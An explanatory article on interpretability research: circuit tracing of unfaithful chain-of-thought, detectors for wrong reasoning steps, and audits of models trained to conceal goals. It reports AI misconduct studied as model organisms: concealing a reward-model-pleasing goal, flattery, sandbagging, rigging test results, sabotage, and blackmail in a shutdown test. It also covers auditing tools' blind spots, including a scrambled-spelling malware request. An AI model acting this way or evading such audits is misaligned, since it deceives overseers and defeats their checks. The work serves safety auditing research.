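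They also varied the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the number the user had given. In the square root problem, the model always calculated that the square root of 64 is 8 and ended with the correct answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way. This is strong evidence that the hint determined the chain of thought in the cosine problem but not in the square root problem.

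Anyone can run this second test, which changes the hint, without looking inside the model. The graph also shows how the hint enters the reasoning, and it can do so for a single response. To run the test, someone must already suspect the hint. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the same was true of their graphs, since they chose the prompts with a clear idea of what they would find. They also describe the example as somewhat artificial.

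Their account also doesn't explain why the model used the hint at all. They suggest that features for flattering the user or for using hints may be involved, but the answer probably depends on what the attention heads attended to, which these graphs don't explain. The later method for explaining attention scores could help.

### Detecting wrong steps

Tracing circuits is slow. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours, and a chain of thought can run to thousands of words. Lindsey and colleagues therefore asked whether the graphs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning differ in general ways that a program could detect.

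In similar work at Meta, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for reasoning steps that are wrong, whether or not they are faithful. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 is unfaithful even though its arithmetic is correct, and a model can also faithfully describe reasoning that is wrong.

The CRV method replaces the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and makes an attribution graph at the end of each written step. It reduces each graph to statistics, such as the number of active features, their average influence and how densely they connect, without trying to interpret the graph. A classifier uses these statistics to predict whether the step is wrong.

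Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on expressions made of "true" and "false", on arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They compared it with ten baselines, which used the model's output scores or its raw internal activity. In the table, AUROC measures how well a method ranks wrong steps above correct ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect ranking. The last column gives the share of correct steps that CRV wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

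| Dataset | Steps | Wrong (%) | CRV AUROC | Best baseline AUROC | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 126,624 | 0.2 | 75.87 | 58.81 | 79.17 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2 | 92.47 | 76.45 | 37.09 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6 | 70.17 | 62.55 | 79.61 |

CRV beat every baseline on all three datasets, so the graphs clearly contain information about errors. The size of its lead is less certain, because a better probe might come closer. The simple probes on the model's activity scored only 53 to 56, and on two of the datasets they did best at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. The correctness labels, which came from a larger Llama model with an automatic check on the first two datasets, were also imperfect. When four of the researchers labelled a sample of about 700 steps, they agreed with the larger model on 84.1%.

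Even in its best result, CRV flags far too many correct steps to be a practical error detector. Out of 1,000 arithmetic steps, about 12 are wrong. At the threshold used in the table, CRV would catch 11 of them and also flag about 366 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say that the method takes too much computing power for routine use, and present it as a scientific tool.

The patterns the classifier learns also depend heavily on the task, so no single pattern seems to mark a wrong step. When trained on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K, it scored 57.04, worse than the best baseline. When trained on GSM8K and tested on true/false expressions, it scored 45.77, below chance. Training on all three datasets together largely solved the problem for arithmetic and GSM8K, but this requires labelled errors from each kind of task.

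A graph made just before the model wrote an arithmetic step still gave an AUROC of 85.95, so some signs of an error are present before it appears in the text.

Zhao and colleagues also used CRV to correct two mistakes. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model first added 5 and 9, then wrongly multiplied 7 by 14. CRV flagged the second step, and they found a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. In the other case, boosting a multiplication feature corrected the handling of a minus sign. These repairs show that the chosen features influence which operation the model performs. The repairs are weaker evidence that the statistics in CRV's classifier reflect the causes of errors, because a feature that promotes multiplication would probably have this effect in many correct steps too.

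### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, addressed faithfulness itself. Their method, CIE-Scorer, makes two descriptions of the same chain of thought and measures how far apart they are. It works as follows:

1. In each sentence, it selects a few important tokens. These are tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence or what came after.
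2. It traces a small attribution graph for those tokens, and a neural network compresses the graph into a vector. This is the internal description of the sentence.
3. It averages the model's activity over the whole sentence at one middle layer and adapts the result to the same format. This is the external description.
4. It links the sentences into two graphs, one for each description, in which connections reflect the order of the sentences and their similarity.
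5. It calculates the distance between the two graphs and labels the reasoning unfaithful if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The distance is

min over π of Σ [α(Aᵢⱼ − Bₖₗ)² + (1 − α)‖xᵢ − yₖ‖²] πᵢₖπⱼₗ

Here x and y are the sentence vectors in the two graphs, and A and B are the strengths of the connections between sentences. The matching π pairs sentences in one graph with sentences in the other, and α sets how much the connections count relative to the sentences. Training pushes this distance down for reasoning that people labelled faithful and up for reasoning they labelled unfaithful.

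Shen and colleagues tested their method on FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of language-model reasoning that people have labelled. The labels mainly cover reasoning that justifies an answer the model has already settled on, and chains whose steps don't really connect to the question or answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared their method with 11 baselines, including a version of CRV and an AI judge that read only the text. The table gives accuracy followed by F1, both as percentages. F1 balances finding the unfaithful cases against avoiding false alarms.

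| Dataset | CIE-Scorer | CRV | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0 / 60.8 | Out of memory | 52.9 / 59.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78.0 / 71.5 | 68.0 / 66.7 | 61.1 / 67.3 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 77.0 / 72.8 | 63.0 / 62.8 | 73.7 / 70.3 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 78.0 / 79.7 | Out of memory | 70.2 / 69.2 |

CIE-Scorer had the best score in every column of the comparison, but its F1 was only 1.4 to 4.2 points higher than that of the best baseline on each dataset. On HLE-Bio, a simple method that tracks the probability of the final answer through the reasoning reached an F1 of 76.2. Compared with CRV, tracing only selected tokens cut peak memory use by about half and the number of traced tokens by about two-thirds.

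A trained detector also transferred fairly well between some subjects, but less well to or from mathematics. On LogicQA, a detector trained on TruthfulQA reached about 90% of the F1 score of one trained on LogicQA itself. Most transfers to or from AQuA, the mathematics dataset, reached less than half the score of a detector trained on the target dataset.

A harder problem is that the scores measure agreement with human annotators, who judged faithfulness from visible signs in the text. Nobody checked their labels against a known mechanism, and an annotator who read Claude's account of carrying the 1 would have had no reason to object to it. The "external" description also comes from the model's own activity, so a large distance doesn't directly mean that the text and the computation disagree. Problems with varied hints, like the cosine example, would be a firmer test because the researcher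 controls where the answer comes from.

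## A model trained to conceal a goal

Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that it had not used, but nobody had trained it to mislead people about arithmetic. To study deliberate concealment, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the model a goal that its users would not want, then trained it not to admit to the goal. They describe this work in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Researchers call a deliberately flawed model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study.

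The goal concerns reward models. Developers often train a language model partly by reinforcement learning. A second model, the reward model, scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers want the scores to reflect what people prefer, but a reward model can have biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that flatter the user. A language model that exploits these biases gets higher scores without giving better answers.

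### Fifty-two invented biases

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, the model was trained on a large amount of text that included invented documents about a fictional paper attributed to the University of Oxford. This fictional paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could do harm, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.

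In the second stage, example responses and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of the biases. This stage also penalised the model for mentioning them, so it learned to conceal its motive when asked. The researchers held back the other five as a test. The model's training text had described these five, but training had never rewarded the model for acting on them.

Lindsey and colleagues report that as the second stage of training went on, the model increasingly acted on the five biases it had not been rewarded for exploiting. For example, according to the invented documents, reward models like poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself, and the model added such verses more and more. It would have had no reason to do so if it had only learned 47 separate habits. It also became more likely to exploit new biases that the researchers described only in the prompt.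 Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models.

A slightly weaker reading is that the model had learned to do whatever a text says AI models get rewarded for. These tests can't easily distinguish that from the model having a goal of its own, but on either reading it had learned much more than a list of habits.

The result also depends on the training method. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, but trained it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses instead of using reinforcement learning. Their model also began to exploit five held-back biases. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring responses generalised less well.

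### The blind auditing game

Anthropic had four teams of researchers investigate the model without telling them its goal, to test whether they could discover it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the three teams with access to the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, this result alone doesn't show which of the two they needed.

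One technique was to have the model write the user's next message. The model had learned to conceal its goal when writing as the assistant, but it had not had the same training for writing as the user, and the messages it wrote sometimes revealed the goal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that in the original study this revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, a rate that is still useful to an auditor who can take hundreds of samples. Having the model continue a third-person description of the assistant's odd behaviour raised the rate to 11.4%. Neither technique worked on the Llama version after its concealment training, so both may depend on gaps in how a model learned to keep its secret.

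Auditors also used sparse autoencoders and found features connected with the hidden goal that were active even during innocuous requests. The autoencoders had been trained on text that included the invented documents, and this mattered a great deal in later audits.

### A feature that is active in every dialogue

Lindsey and colleagues already knew the model's goal and used circuit tracing to study how it affects the model's responses. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found one feature that represents the idea of reward-model biases. In ordinary text, this feature was active almost only in passages about the invented Oxford study or the biases described in that study.

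They then presented each of 100 short questions and statements in two ways, as plain text and as a user's message in a dialogue with an assistant. The feature was active in all 100 dialogues but in only one of the plain texts. The exception was a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems. Five other features seemed related to the biases, though the texts that activated them most were harder to interpret. These features were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the plain texts.

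The transcoder was trained on text that included the invented documents but no dialogues, so it can't have learned to associate the feature with dialogues. The connection must come from the model, and Lindsey and colleagues think it probably formed in the second stage of training, when the model learned to pursue the goal in its role as the assistant. They suggest looking for other features tied to the dialogue format to find a model's most ingrained characteristics.

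A feature that is active in every dialogue can't explain by itself why the model exploits a bias in one response and not in another. Explaining the difference requires identifying what else the feature combines with.

### Poems, law schools and soup

In the first example, the user asks for a one-line poem. The model writes one and then adds a rhyme about the task, beginning "And now". Lindsey and colleagues made an attribution graph for the word "And". Features for the dialogue format and for AI activate the bias features. Together, the bias features and features for poetry activate features for adding to a text that seems finished, some of which promote "And now". Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of an added verse from about 48% to about 12%.

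In the second, the user asks for some top law schools. The model lists five, then abruptly changes the subject. In 50 sampled continuations, it told the user to call 9-1-1 about crimes 42% of the time and encouraged the user to vote 56% of the time. Both match biases from the documents, which claim that reward models score advice to call 9-1-1 higher in legal contexts and advice to vote higher in political ones. In the graph, the bias features combine with features for law to promote openings such as "Remember" and "By the way". They also activate features for voting and for reporting emergencies or suspicious activity. When the bias features were suppressed, 6% of continuations mentioned 9-1-1 and none mentioned voting.

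In the third, the user asks for the best ingredient to put in a soup, in one word, and the model answers "Chocolate". The bias features contribute only weakly, partly through features for baking ingredients. Most of the support for "chocolate" comes from features unrelated to reward models or chocolate, such as those for herbs. Lindsey and colleagues infer that training had built a direct habit of mentioning chocolate whenever the subject is cooking. Although the bias features contributed only weakly, suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables".

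| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Normal result | Bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advising the user to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Encouraging the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Putting chocolate in soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

Three prompts are too few to tell whether untrained behaviours depend on the general goal while trained ones become habits. The advice to vote doesn't fit this pattern, since the model had learned it directly and yet it vanished completely. One possible reason is that the training tied this advice to political discussions. A question about law schools is only loosely political, so a habit limited to those discussions might not have applied.

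The soup example also matters for auditing because the same odd behaviour can come from a goal, a habit or both, and an auditor can't tell which from the response alone. Removing the bias features might leave the habit intact on other recipes, and training away the habit would leave the goal.

### How much the researchers knew beforehand

These circuits connect a represented goal to behaviour. The model learned about the biases from documents, and the features that represent them affect what it writes to users, including advice that nobody trained it to give. A probe could not show this effect. However, the experiments only suppress features, which is weaker evidence than a swap like the one from Texas to California. The three graphs show how the model exploits biases, but none of them traces a response in which it denies having the goal, so they don't explain the concealment.

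The conditions were also unusually favourable. Lindsey and colleagues knew the goal, so they knew which features to look for and which odd responses to trace. Other researchers had implanted the goal using a large set of documents that stated it. The transcoder was trained partly on those documents, so its training data included many examples of the concept an auditor would need to find. A goal that emerged by accident might have no documents describing it and no single feature that clearly represents it.

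There is direct evidence that the last of these conditions matters. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that play the auditing game on their own, using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. They therefore raise the possibility that the first kind of autoencoder is essentially a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating text.

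### The same game played by AI agents

Human auditors can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can compare tools over repeated runs. In Anthropic's first version, a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas. When many of them worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. The researchers also used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

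In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the game with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, V, receives the model's activity h at one token and describes it in ordinary text. The second, R, has to reconstruct the activity from this text alone. Training minimises

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so a description has to contain enough information to recover the original vector. Nothing in this formula requires the descriptions to be true. They do contain invented details, and the researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens.

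They trained this tool, and a sparse autoencoder for comparison, on generic text without the invented documents. Agents using the new tool could identify the underlying cause of the model's behaviour even without access to its training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the tool's descriptions of the model's activity mentioned known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for individual biases but not the idea that connected them, and it did not reliably help the agents.

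Two details qualify this success. The tool started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the documents. The researchers also applied it just before the middle of the model, because Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for the biases there. A version trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but never the reward model. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not have earlier feature work to indicate where to look.

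The simplest tool worked very well on the right data. Agents that could search only the first-stage training text often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the new tool didn't help them any further. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to be in the second stage and mostly searched there.

For the Llama version of the model, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a publicly available autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. They found a feature that was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as by giving needless decimal places or recommending films, and also on the documents themselves. In the original Llama model, however, the feature mostly responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers knew the goal when they found the feature, and they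 say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, took a different approach to the Llama version. They made hundreds of models with known planted behaviours and trained one small set of additional weights that makes such models describe what they have learned. When they added these weights to the reward-bias model and asked it 100 general questions, its answers revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without the weights. None of the answers stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. Natural language autoencoders, by contrast, helped agents find the root cause but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours found.

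### Fifty-six other secrets

One planted goal is a narrow basis for judging tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of flattering the user. They trained all of them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses, of which only one had to be right. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. These are some of the results when it had an additional tool:

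| Additional tool | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain text continuation, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three most effective tools don't examine the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in some cases. On a model biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with autoencoder features, which led it to ask about AI policy. Forcing the first words of the answer, with help from a second model, worked in 15 of 16. On models whose training had directly penalised confessions, tools that use the model's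 internal activity lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points on average.

Part of the difficulty is using the evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Shenoy and colleagues later reached 59% on AuditBench with their additional weights. They describe this as clearly better than the 53% of the next-best tool in their comparison, but it is only one point above the 58.0% in the table.

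None of these audits tested attribution graphs against other tools, so nobody has measured whether circuits help find a hidden goal. The nearest evidence comes from lists of features, and simpler tools did better than these lists on AuditBench. A graph might help an agent see how a feature for programming contests leads to a cheating answer, but someone would first have to choose a suspicious response to trace.

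*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a smaller study, reports that interpretability tools helped auditors extract secrets, such as a forbidden word, but the best prompting attacks helped more. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret internally, in which case these tools can't find the secret. The reward-bias model was easier to audit in this respect because its bias features were active in every dialogue.

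Other tests concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to identify the sandbaggers among ten models. Autoencoders and probes looked promising only after the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't strong evidence that the tools would have helped the team win.

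Audits that only examine behaviour can work well when a model doesn't conceal its goal. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a researcher who reviewed the results correctly classified all five models within two hours. The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging obscured it.

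### Planted behaviours as a test

All these results come from behaviours that researchers planted, and the method of planting may determine which tools succeed. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 small models and three harmless behaviours, including a preference for Italian food and a tendency to mention submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The results from four interpretability tools varied greatly with the training method. No ranking of the methods held across all behaviours, tools and types of model, but behaviours were often harder to detect when the researchers blended them into a model's original training than when they added them in a separate stage afterwards. Behaviours that a model learned by imitating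 another model's responses were generally even harder to detect. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful information that the researchers left them out of the main results.

In *How to train your model organism* (2026), agents that could only converse with a model were more likely to discover its planted bias if the model readily put that bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. Good results on such models may therefore be weak evidence that the same methods would work on a model that has learned to conceal its behaviour.

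## What is lost between single features and a full graph

The agents in AuditBench got little help from lists of active features. A list doesn't show which of its features affect the answer. Anthropic describes an example from a test scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 discovers that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model generally recognises the test and refuses to use the affair for blackmail. Researchers found several features related to desperation, which responded to similar texts and promoted similar tokens. Only one of them fed later features for acting on desperation, while the others fed features for discussing it. Boosting that feature, but not any of the others, made the model resort to blackmail.

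A graph adds these connections, but making one loses information too. Lindsey and colleagues gained useful insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those prompts.

### What each diagram omits

Even the successful diagrams have large gaps:

| Behaviour | Units in the diagram | An important omission |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing "Mary" | Attention heads | What the MLP layers contribute |
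| Naming Austin | CLT features | How the model links a state to its capital |
| Rhyming with "grab it" | CLT features | Why attention heads fetch the planned word |
| Closing nested brackets | Neurons and attention channels | 48 neurons and 11 channels that researchers removed by hand |
| Breaking lines | Features and curves | How the model combines the widths of several earlier lines |
| Adding 36 and 59 | CLT features | Whether the addition table is in the model or comes from the transcoder |
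| Serving a concealed goal | CLT features | How the model conceals the goal |

A more accurate transcoder alone would fill few of these gaps, because they have other causes, such as frozen attention patterns and the choice of prompts.

### Four measures of coverage

Ameisen and colleagues use several measures of the gaps that do come from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). One is reconstruction error, the difference between the CLT's estimate of each MLP output and the real output, relative to the real output's size and averaged over layers. It was about 11.5% for the 18-layer research model, using a CLT with 10 million features, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using one with 30 million. This is a lenient test because the CLT receives the original model's activity at every layer, so an error in one layer doesn't affect the input to the next.

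In the harder test mentioned earlier, the replacement model ran on its own and matched the 18-layer model's next token in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the 18-layer model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so 50% is not the rate on ordinary text.

The other two measures apply to attribution graphs. One is completeness, the share of weighted input that doesn't come from error nodes, as in the pruning example. The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of influence on the output that someone can trace all the way back to the prompt without reaching an error node. Ameisen and colleagues give these values for example graphs from the 18-layer model:

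| Replacement for the MLP layers | Completeness | Replacement score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The two kinds of graph are almost equally complete, but the CLT graph has a much higher replacement score, probably mostly because its paths are shorter. If the CLT explains 80% of the input at every step, about 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 of the influence along a path of 2.3 steps is free of errors. For the separate transcoders, the figure is 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. These are close to the actual replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, though partly by luck, since the path lengths come from a different prompt. The shorter paths are only an advantage if the missing steps don't matter.

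None of these scores applies to the simplified diagrams that researchers publish. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem".

### Error nodes, narrow features and silent features

Average scores can hide a failure on a single prompt. In one example, a user asks for malware using scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. The graph contains features related to refusal at the start of the answer, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so no one can trace what triggered the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues aren't surprised, because a CLT is likely to do badly on text so unlike ordinary prompts. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often write such text, so graphs may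 be least complete for the prompts auditors most need to understand.

Features can also be too narrow, as with the word "during", which is called feature splitting. In a related problem, absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases. The general feature may then be active on US cities except New York and Los Angeles, and a researcher who labels it "US cities" would wrongly expect it to be active on New York. Splitting also makes it hard to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism on two prompts, because their graphs may contain different features for the same idea. Smaller CLTs have broader features but capture less of the computation. Some researchers have proposed autoencoders that learn broad and narrow features together.

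Supernodes partly make up for narrow features, but researchers build them from labels that may be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the addition features from sample texts alone, they mistook the lookup feature for 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 often came next in those texts. They could correct this only because they could run all 10,000 sums, and nobody can list every case for a feature related to refusal.

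Graphs show only active features, so they omit features whose inactivity helps explain the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress them. When the model invents an answer, the suppression of these "can't answer" features is part of the explanation. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". This works if someone already suspects which contrast matters. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for those that become active when a single other feature is removed, but they had not yet developed this into a method.

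### Connections that hold for every prompt

Virtual weights don't depend on the prompt, but interference makes them hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature for saying the name of a game and found that many of its largest weights linked it to features with no clear relation to games. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active on the same text, and such a weight doesn't affect what the model does.

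To filter out this interference, they multiply the virtual weight V from feature i to feature j by a measure of how often the two are active together:

adjusted weight = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here, a is a feature's activity and E is the average over a large body of text. If the two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. The game feature's strongest remaining connections were much easier to interpret.

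The same calculation removes some connections that matter. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so their adjusted weight is also zero. This removes the links that switch off the "can't answer" features. The adjustment can also make a tiny virtual weight look important just because two features often occur together. It leaves out all connections through attention heads.

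### How well graphs predict interventions

A graph with high coverage may still misrepresent the model's mechanism. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues took pairs of features and compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that influence ranked all the effects correctly. The graphs are therefore a good guide to which experiments are worth running.

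The local replacement model predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. The researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the results at later layers. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but their normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Over further layers, the predicted direction gradually became less accurate and the predicted size could become badly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. The researchers suspect this happens because the replacement model's normalisation is frozen, so it can't dampen a change as the original model's does.

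The published interventions are an easier test to pass. They usually change a whole supernode, or group of related features, and check whether other groups become more or less active. Researchers typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. This can confirm that Texas features promote "Austin", but not that every edge in the graph has the right strength.

### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

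A small network with known wiring shows how a CLT can reproduce every output and still get the mechanism wrong. Its designers set the weights by hand so that it determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer then has one neuron:

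i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 only if both pairs differ. The second step depends on the first, and breaking the link between the layers makes the network fail.

The designers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. When training favoured few active features strongly enough, the CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features were each active for one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, such as a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1. Each wrote the correct values of e, f, g and h to the first layer and the final answer to the second. Its graph would show the inputs leading directly to the answer, with no path from e or g to i. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept the second step.

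The sparsity penalty explains why, because it depends on the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a joint length of √2 ≈ 1.41, while two features that each write one such vector have a total of 2. Letting an active feature write to another layer therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature there, even if the new feature would match what the network does.

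A shortcut that matches the original network's output on one input can differ from it on another. Suppose that a shortcut feature has the score a − b + c − d, a threshold of 3, and a decoder that divides its activity by 4. For the input above, the score is 4 and the output is 1, which is correct. If c changes to 0.55 and d to −0.55, the original network gives e = 1, g = 0.1 and i = 0.1, but the shortcut gives 3.1 / 4 ≈ 0.78. A graph that left out the middle step would be a poor guide to this input.

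The evidence from real language models is less direct. A CLT for GPT-2 small had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the two tools also produced conflicting explanations of how the model recites the word "sell" in a well-known software licence. With the CLT, the word seemed to come almost directly from features for the licence's tokens, as if the model had only memorised it. The separate transcoders revealed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which had no counterpart in the CLT graph. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the separate transcoders could be the misleading ones. Still, the toy network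 is a good reason to be careful with direct edges, including the one from Dallas to "say Austin".

### Many circuits for the same behaviour

The toy network had one mechanism, which its designers knew. In a trained network, the usual tests may accept many different explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to check nearly every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, for example:

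(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

They first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and keeping every version that still gave the right answers, which left 85 circuits. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activity and with the neurons feeding it. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

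They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways to compute XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they could be placed in the network in 159 different ways. So even experiments that intervene on the model don't automatically single out one explanation.

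Larger networks made the problem worse. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations, but not to one.

These counts somewhat overstate the practical problem. A circuit didn't have to be as small as possible, so some of the 85 may differ only by a few unnecessary connections. The networks also had only two inputs, which leaves very few cases for telling explanations apart, while a language model handles far more varied text. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could shrink in language models, but argue that someone would have to show this. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the model. That is reasonable for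 repairing a classifier, but less satisfactory for finding out whether a model actually carried out a step, because two explanations that predict the same answers can disagree about that.

### Choosing a later year

The way GPT-2 small completes year ranges is one of the few behaviours in a real language model for which different explanations can be compared. The prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" should continue with a number above 11. As Goodfire describes it, a 2023 study by Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced the comparison to particular MLP neurons. Each neuron suppresses years below the starting year and promotes years above it, so its effect shifts as the starting year changes.

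Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with about 590,000 features on the same model, made a graph for the 1711 prompt, and examined how the most influential features behaved for starting years across the century. Some features seemed to compare years. The strongest feature for the answer "18" was most active just before the larger years in lists of dates, and once before a date in Roman numerals. But its effect on the answer hardly depended on the starting year. It favoured numbers above 60, so it could promote 62 even after a starting year of 1790.

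Other features were very narrow. One affected the answer only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, and another only when it was 1711. Some features had no obvious role in the task. One promoted even numbers after odd ones and was most active in phrases such as "pros and cons", where an opposite comes next. Another promoted multiples of 5.

The CLT found relevant features without the many experiments of the earlier study, but those features showed a mixture of general preferences and special cases, whereas the earlier study had found a fairly simple comparison between years. The procedure may explain part of the difference. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined results from many prompts, which would have filtered out features that matter only for 1711. Goodfire also measured what each feature promotes separately, but several features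 whose individual effects don't depend on the starting year could together produce a proper comparison. As with line widths, the CLT may have split one simple operation into many pieces.

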